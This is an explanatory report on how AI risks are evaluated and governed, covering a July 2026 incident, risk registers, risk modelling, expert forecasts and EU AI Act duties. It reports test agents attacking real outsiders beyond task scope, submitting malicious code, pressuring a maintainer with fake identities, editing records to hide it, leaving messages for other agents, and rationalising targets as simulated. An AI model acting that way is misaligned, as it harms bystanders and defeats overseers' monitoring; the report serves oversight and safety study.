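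The UN Panel argued in its Preliminary Report that evaluators should test the system people actually use, not only the model inside it. Filters, instructions, tools and human supervision can make the same model safer or more dangerous. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive cyber work, without the safety filters built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. A test without filters can reveal a lot about the underlying technology's abilities but may greatly overstate what a Fable 5 customer could do with it. Testing every product would be more accurate, but it would take far more staff, and developers can change a filter overnight.

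### The July 2026 incident

Testing a dangerous ability can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

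In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

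The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But in several cases the agents nearly succeeded, and were stopped by alert people rather than a technical barrier, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The agents reached the internet through access AISI had deliberately given them, not by breaking out of the test environment, and nobody was watching what they did online. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

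In some runs, the agent misbehaved partly because a mistake in the instructions led it to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

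Other testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test connected it to the open internet. The break-in at Hugging Face the same month began during an evaluation run by OpenAI. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that monitoring built for the test should have been running from the start.

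AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. However, tests that restrict internet access may underestimate what a model could do for real attackers, who can use the internet freely.

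### What AISI found in October

Mythos 5 may have mistakenly believed that the people it targeted were part of the exercise, since it called them "personas" during the test. To find out whether that belief was reasonable, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a simulated internet in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

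When the researchers added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 facts, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Regulators therefore can't rely only on an agent's own answers to predict how it will behave.

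Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it saw signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was itself an AI. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", though they can't establish what in Mythos 5's training caused it. Such reasoning could make monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads it may accept the excuse.

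The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1 per cent or fewer, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, as did Mythos 5 when it stopped, so GPT-5.5 might attempt an attack if it were easier.

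### Models that recognise a test

The fall from 60 per cent to 1 per cent or less may reflect a real improvement from Anthropic's training. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the effect of this suspicion from that of the training.

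Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked partly because it believed nobody could get hurt, its 32 per cent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real network. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of a problem, because in July Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

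Hiding a test from the model being tested is difficult. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, an agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Evaluators could make their tests more convincing by using more real services, but using real services also made the July test dangerous.

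### Checking a company's own assessment

Some companies publish their own risk assessments. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post explaining Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the 186-page report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of misalignment leading to catastrophic harm was low.

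METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of that conclusion in October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

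The review shows that an outsider with access can discover things an ordinary reader could not. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer can also judge a conclusion separately from the reasons for it. This matters here because a risk that is low only because models are limited will rise as they improve. Anthropic's report covered the situation in mid-July, and the company had already released newer models by the time the review appeared.

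But METR could review only the evidence that existed, and if a company's tests can't detect a hidden tendency, a more careful reading of the results won't reveal it. METR also depends on companies for access. For an earlier review, published in March (METR, 2026), Anthropic voluntarily gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other non-public evidence. METR has no power to delay a release if it is dissatisfied.

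Such reviews can be more useful when they examine several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. METR also stated whether the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The common period makes the companies easier to compare, and the statement on redactions helps readers judge how far to rely on a redacted report. AISI is also giving METR the records of the July incident for an independent review.

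## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be

Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but a minister deciding what to spend on defences also needs to know how likely a real attack is and how much damage it would do. Many governments already make such estimates for other emergencies in national risk registers, which are lists of possible disasters that officials score on the same scales so that they can compare a flood with a cyberattack.

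### The British method

Britain published its latest National Risk Register in July 2026. It covers 95 risks and is the public version of a government assessment, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) page. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. This is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, officials assume that up to half the population falls ill. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the assessment.

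Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page defines likelihood as the chance that the scenario occurs at least once in a set period. The impact score is based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | Catastrophic |
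| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Minor |

The two scores place each risk on a grid. The pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A cyberattack on water infrastructure has the same likelihood score but only a moderate impact, with up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. An official with money to address only one of these risks can see which would do more harm.

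A cyberattack and a pandemic with the same likelihood score on the grid are not equally likely, because officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. They use the shorter period for malicious risks because threats from people change faster. If the annual chance stays the same, a 10 per cent chance over two years is about 23 per cent over five. The verbal labels are also inconsistent. The guide labels the pandemic's 5–25 per cent likelihood "high", while Infosecurity Magazine gives "highly unlikely" as the term for the same band in the cyber scenarios. Both labels are reasonable, since a 10 per cent chance is generally low but high for a catastrophe. However, a reader who saw only the labels would think the two likelihoods were very different.

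The scales are least informative at the ends. Officials give a national loss of drinking water an impact score of 5, the maximum, so human extinction could not score higher. Chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion both score 1. Such differences matter little when planning for storms but a great deal for the gravest AI risks.

### AI as a chronic risk

The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that erodes the economy, security or way of life. It reserves the grid for acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response, so AI has no place of its own there. AI still affects the acute risks, because it can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Whenever officials update the register, they must show how chronic risks such as AI could make each acute risk worse.

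The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term risks. Officials reviewed the evidence on each, held workshops on how it might develop and mapped its links to other risks. The pages on AI cover biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few technology companies. They also link AI to biological attacks and to a possible arms race between countries. Officials gave none of these a probability because they consider traditional probabilistic assessment less effective for systemic, enduring risks.

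If AI displaced office workers over fifteen years, there would be no single event, so it would be unclear what a likelihood of "at least once in five years" meant. The impact would also depend on the period officials chose, since each year's losses might look moderate while the total was catastrophic. And if AI did much of its damage through fraud and cyberattacks, a separate score for AI would count some of that damage twice.

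However, a single "chronic" label for AI hides the difference between its sudden and gradual risks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) contrasts the slow polarisation of society through social media with an error in an AI-run electricity grid that causes a widespread blackout. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

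The government has begun to prepare for sudden incidents anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in October that the government would create a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Such an incident would fit the national register's definition of an acute risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis (2026), had said in February that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. But the scenarios in that register do not appear on the national register's grid, where ministers could compare them with pandemics and power cuts.

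The main argument against adding an incident involving AI agents to the risk register is uncertainty. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. But the register already includes other uncertain risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts the likelihood of a mass digital outage at from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and its impact at from moderate to catastrophic. A similarly wide range for an incident involving AI agents would at least show planners what the government was assuming.

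### The American assessment

A 2022 US law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, carried out the assessment and examined six risks: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes and collisions with asteroids or comets.

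RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* found that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It treated AI largely as something that could make other disasters more likely or more harmful, including nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of economies or governments. It also considered whether humanity could lose control over its own future.

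RAND gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from craters and telescope surveys, but AI has no comparable record, and its dangers depend on how people use systems that do not exist yet. RAND's approach also risks double counting. If AI helped start a nuclear war, the same deaths would count under both AI and nuclear war, so a reader could not simply add the two probabilities. A useful estimate would have to include how much AI changes the chance of each other disaster.

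### Multiplying the steps

Analysts can produce such an estimate through risk modelling, in which they break a harm into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Nuclear engineers did this on a large scale in the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. They used fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which follow a first failure forwards and branch according to whether each safety system works.

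A very simple model of a deliberate attack has three steps:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × P(damage given success)

The second and third probabilities are conditional, meaning that each assumes the previous step has happened. The table applies the formula, with invented figures, to a criminal gang that uses an AI agent to attack a hospital network.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
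|---|---|---|---|
| The gang attempts an attack this year | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| It gets into the network, if it tries | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Patients come to serious harm, if it gets in | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **All three happen** | **0.1%** | **0.8%** | **6.4%** |

The high estimate for each of the three steps is four times the low one, so the high estimate for the result is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times the low one. A fourth step with the same uncertainty would raise this to 256 times.

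The extremes come from assuming that the analysts are wrong in the same direction at every step. If their errors are unrelated, some will cancel out. Suppose each range in the table has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, and the analysts are as likely to overestimate by a given factor as to underestimate by it. The 90 per cent range for the result then runs from about 0.24 to 2.7 per cent, a factor of 11.

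For AI, however, the errors are probably related. An AI system that is better than expected at writing malicious code is probably also better than expected at avoiding detection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume the steps' parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Correcting it takes a lot of work, because analysts might need to estimate the relationship between each pair of parameters. There are 10 pairs for 5 parameters and 45 pairs for 10.

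Even a rough model can help a government choose what to do. In the invented example, better backups that halved the chance of harm after a break-in would halve the total risk, whether that risk started at 0.1 or 6.4 per cent. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about comparing models. Two teams might disagree widely about the expected damage but agree on which of three protective measures would reduce it most.

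Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a fuller version of this method in 2025. Analysts first use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how an AI with a given score on a capability test would change each step, for example by increasing the number of attackers or their chance of success. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value from the range for each step and combines these values to produce a range for the annual damage.

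Krystal Jackson and colleagues prefer a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and new evidence about one factor changes the probabilities of others. It can include defenders as well as attackers, and it is meant to show when a risk has crossed a limit that should trigger an audit or a pause. But a standard network cannot represent a loop, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond. The number of probabilities it needs can also grow very quickly, since a factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of 1,024 combinations.

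### What reactor engineers could rely on

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They found that AI does not meet several conditions that the older engineering methods depend on.

| Condition | A nuclear reactor | A frontier AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts can list the main ways it could fail | Its parts are well understood | It has many uses, and people keep finding more |
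| It works within known limits | Engineers design it for set conditions | It works in open-ended settings with unpredictable people |
| The risk stays fairly stable | The design changes slowly | New models, attackers and defenders can change the risk within months |
| Analysts can check estimates against records | Its parts have a history of failures | The worst events have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented |

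The first condition matters most for the total. If a model covers five routes to disaster and there are twenty, its total leaves out the other fifteen. The workshop participants therefore thought many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk. Such a model can still help analysts compare the routes it covers, but a regulator who wants assurance that the total risk is below some limit needs an upper bound.

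The last condition is hard to meet because nobody can fully validate a model of catastrophe until catastrophes have happened, and the model is meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the model instead. In the hospital example, researchers could check the estimate for the break-in by running an uplift study, like those on biological weapons, with novice hackers and a test network. The study would not test the estimate of how many gangs will try.

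The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. They want common standards for reporting test results, and tests designed for particular scenarios. Analysts should record the assumptions behind each figure and revise their models on fixed dates and whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. They should also run several models with different structures, as climate scientists do, because they can be more confident in results that agree and can find out which assumption is responsible when results differ.

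The institutional proposals may be harder to carry out. The participants thought an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. They supported publishing general findings but sharing the details of attack scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They also supported shielding people from legal liability when they disclose a risk in good faith. Jackson and Murray helped write both the paper and the two methods it compares, so they have an interest in seeing risk modelling succeed. But they also warn that a more detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

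### Asking experts

When records and experiments are lacking, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgements. In a Delphi study, experts first answer separately and anonymously. A facilitator then shows them the spread of answers and the reasons given, and they can revise their own answers, sometimes over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one, but people may still move towards the majority simply because it is the majority.

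RAND has used this method for AI policy. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports on an online Delphi study with 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to identify the most promising ways to make a catastrophe less likely.

Analysts can also give more weight to experts who have shown good judgement. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer test questions whose answers the analysts already know. For each question, an expert gives a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. If one expert's ranges contain the answer for nine questions out of ten and another's for only four, the first gets more weight. Experts could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards them for being precise.

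Test questions work best when they resemble the real one. An expert who knows how many hospitals suffered ransomware attacks last year may still be poor at estimating what next year's AI agents will do. Jackson and colleagues also found that people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare. Good general forecasters might partly replace them, but it is unclear whether these forecasters can judge something as technical as AI's effect on one step of a cyberattack.

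Some analysts have tried replacing human experts with language models, which are cheaper and always available. The models' estimates can be consistent and plausible, but nobody has shown that they are accurate for catastrophic AI risks. Using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems is also circular, especially if a capable model can infer how the estimate will be used.

### How to combine the answers

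Analysts who want a single figure also need a rule for combining the experts' estimates, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of experts. If three experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, the mean is 3.7 per cent, most of which comes from the highest estimate.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 10 per cent gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The three experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.111. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives about 0.0104, which corresponds to a probability of 1.0 per cent.

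The difference could change a policy decision. A measure that cost £200 million and was certain to prevent a £10 billion disaster would be worth buying if the chance of the disaster were above 2 per cent. A government that consulted the same three people would buy it if it used the ordinary average of their estimates, but not if it used the geometric mean.

Neither rule is always right. The ordinary average makes sense if one of the three experts is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are looking at the same problem and are equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. But a single very low estimate can pull the geometric mean down a long way. If the lowest estimate were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean would fall from 1.0 to 0.1 per cent, while the ordinary average would barely change. Analysts should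 therefore choose the rule before they see the estimates, and publish the individual estimates along with the result.

### What forecasting panels have found

Several panels have given numerical estimates of harm from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) debated long-term risks and tried to persuade one another. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a study of AI and biological risk, published in 2025.

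| Panel | Sample | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, not all of whom got this question | Will AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| Biological risk study, 2025 | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | Will people cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000, in a given year? | 0.3% for experts, or 1.5% if AI can match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test |

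These answers are not directly comparable, because the questions cover different harms and periods. Small changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts asked another group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by an inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. Yet the median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question. People evidently do not have a precise probability in mind when they answer.

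The tournament's participants had months to exchange arguments, but the AI experts' median estimate of the risk was still about eight times the superforecasters'. A government that used the experts' median would therefore plan for a much higher risk than one that used the superforecasters'.

The two groups' shorter-term forecasts give some reason to trust the experts over the superforecasters, although predicting test scores is different from predicting whether civilisation survives. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, including this one, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent.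 Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

In the study of biological risk, most experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate of the annual risk if AI reached that level therefore applied. It was 1.5 per cent, five times their estimate without that condition. Because the institute had asked a conditional question, the forecast remained useful even though most experts were wrong about the timing.

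Other forecasters have expected too much too soon. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI became good at reading scans, but hospitals still need radiologists. The damage AI does depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do, so estimates of harm need forecasts of both.

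### The case for numbers

Numerical estimates make it possible to compare risks. Ministers who must choose between flood barriers, vaccines and defences against AI-assisted attacks implicitly judge the probabilities, even if no one writes them down. If officials publish their estimates, other people can at least challenge them.

Numerical forecasts also make forecasters accountable, because their accuracy can be scored. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0. On the mathematics question, the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent earns a score of about 0.95 and the experts' 8.6 per cent about 0.84. Nobody could score an expert who had said only that a gold medal was "possible". One question proves little, but a pattern would emerge over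 a hundred.

Governments also need numbers for cost-benefit analysis, as in the example of the £200 million measure. If they only have to know whether the probability is above or below 2 per cent, they do not need an exact figure. This is often easier to judge, and analysts can stop refining an estimate once they know which side of the threshold it falls on.

### When nobody can list the outcomes

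The main objection to these methods is that they give false precision when nobody can list what might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes not knowing how likely a harm is from not knowing what the harm could be. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With frontier AI, there may be important harms that nobody has thought of. Analysts can't assign probabilities to those harms, and they make matters worse if they assume that future disasters will resemble past ones.

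A standard insurance model multiplies the frequency of each type of disaster by its average cost and adds up the results. The total omits disasters that nobody has imagined, because they have no estimated frequency or cost. Analysts who rely only on past losses make the same mistake with disasters that people have imagined but never seen.

Some governments write scenarios without giving them probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* follows an earlier set that British officials used to test their policies against different futures. Leaving out probabilities avoids false precision, but a minister who reads several frightening scenarios still doesn't know which one to spend the most money preparing for.

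Carpenter and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. One team would write detailed accounts of possible disasters, including their causes and what might limit the damage. A separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision makers would receive a summary, and the teams would then repeat the process, each learning from the other's work.

American insurers already estimate the severity of hypothetical terrorist attacks. In 2024 a federal insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Nothing like this had happened in Atlanta, but the insurers could estimate the cost because they knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area.

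The example is limited because the instructions asked for the losses if the bomb went off, not for the chance that it would. Insurers know a lot about the price of a building in Atlanta but may know no more than anyone else about the chance that an AI system escapes human control. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that their process can improve on estimates based only on past events, but their result depends on assumptions about how well the teams work and how much they cost. Only a trial would show whether those assumptions are realistic.

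Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable, because more things have to be true at once, but often makes it more convincing. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This should help, because the underwriters, who estimate the probability, would not have spent weeks making the story believable. Carpenter and colleagues think the process could reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency, because underwriters would have to examine how each disaster could happen.

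A government cannot tell how many disasters it has failed to imagine, however many scenarios it writes. Britain's register partly allows for this. Many emergencies have similar consequences, such as power cuts, overloaded hospitals and failed communications, so the government keeps stockpiles and response teams that it can use whatever the cause. For example, a hospital with a working generator is better protected against an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid, even if nobody has estimated how likely such an attack is.

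## Legal duties to assess risk in the European Union and California

The European Union and California have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to assess their models' risks and send some of the results to the authorities. Officials who score a risk in a national register, by contrast, have no power over the company that creates it. The EU's AI Act also lets regulators check the developers' assessments, and in October 2026 they began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems.

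### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because many people use the model or because it could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

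A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The law presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the model's test results, number of users, autonomy and access to tools.

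When lawmakers set the threshold, a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and only a handful of companies had models with systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold as hardware and training methods improve.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold. It may know this before training begins, because developers book computing power in advance. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, it adds the model to a public list, and the company can later ask for a reassessment.

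### From a list of risks to a decision

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, four duties. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to assess the risks. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show the Commission that they comply with the Act, and other companies must show this another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused.

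Suppose a signatory is preparing to release a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Under the Code, it would go through five steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, and describe how each could lead to harm.
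2. It analyses each risk with published research, capability evaluations and risk models. For cyberattacks, it might run the model on simulated networks and trace how a criminal gang could use it.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability, a score or a description in words.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with tiers that it has defined beforehand. One tier might begin where the model can break into a company's network without human help.
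5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model with its reasoning and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on sale.

Each company sets its own acceptable level of risk. It must define its risk tiers in measurable terms, justify them and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum probability of disaster. Two signatories to the Code could therefore get the same test results and make different decisions, each following its own published criteria. In Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions, by contrast, the government fixed the levels in advance.

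There is a case for this arrangement, because nobody yet knows where the tiers should lie, and a number that lawmakers chose in 2024 might already look wrong. The AI Office also receives every signatory's framework, so it can compare them and press the laxer companies to explain the difference. But the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is, so a company can defend almost any serious method to the Office.

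If the risk exceeds the company's own limit, or the company can foresee that it soon will, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment before going further. The weakness is that the people who judge whether the limit has been reached work for the company that wants to release the model.

The Code therefore requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other serious harms.

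### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to determine whether a company is complying, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model for these evaluations.

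According to its *Article 93* page, the European Commission can then request that the company take steps to comply with the law, add safeguards where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission requests any measures, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally binding.

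A company that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

These powers go well beyond those of the British and American institutes, which test models only if the developers agree. However, a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the Office has to notice a problem and gather enough evidence before it can act. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Several companies release new models every few months, so the unit can probably examine only a few of them closely.

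In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin describes another weakness of market restrictions. A company can say it has shut down the model in question and moved on to another. Pandit would like regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off agents' internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Such safeguards would address how a company runs its tests, which recalling one model leaves unchanged.

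### The qualified alert

The AI Office can identify dangers itself or learn of them through a qualified alert, a formal notice from the scientific panel of independent experts (the EU panel). The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at the level of the whole Union, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground lets the panel flag a model that took little computing power to train but turned out to be dangerous. The alert must name a contact at the company and give the facts and reasons behind it.

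At least a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, must agree. One-third of the members, or 20, can first ask the Commission to demand information from a company, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office can refuse it.

After an alert, the Commission informs the member states' representatives on the AI Board and may use any of its powers to investigate. It can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which triggers the duties in Article 55. But the alert doesn't oblige the Commission to take either step. Its main effect is to present a reasoned suspicion to officials who have the power to act, and who would have to explain why they ignored it if harm followed.

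An open letter can't reliably do either of these things. An alert is slower, though, because 31 people have to agree, and experts who see only public information may have little basis for suspicion. The low standard of "reason to suspect" helps, because if members had to prove the danger first, they would need documents that only the Commission can demand.

The rules on independence are stricter than the UN Panel's in one respect, because the European Commission publishes each expert's declaration of interests, as Tucker and colleagues want the UN to do. Members are not allowed to have conflicts of interest with AI providers. Most work at universities, and the rest come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

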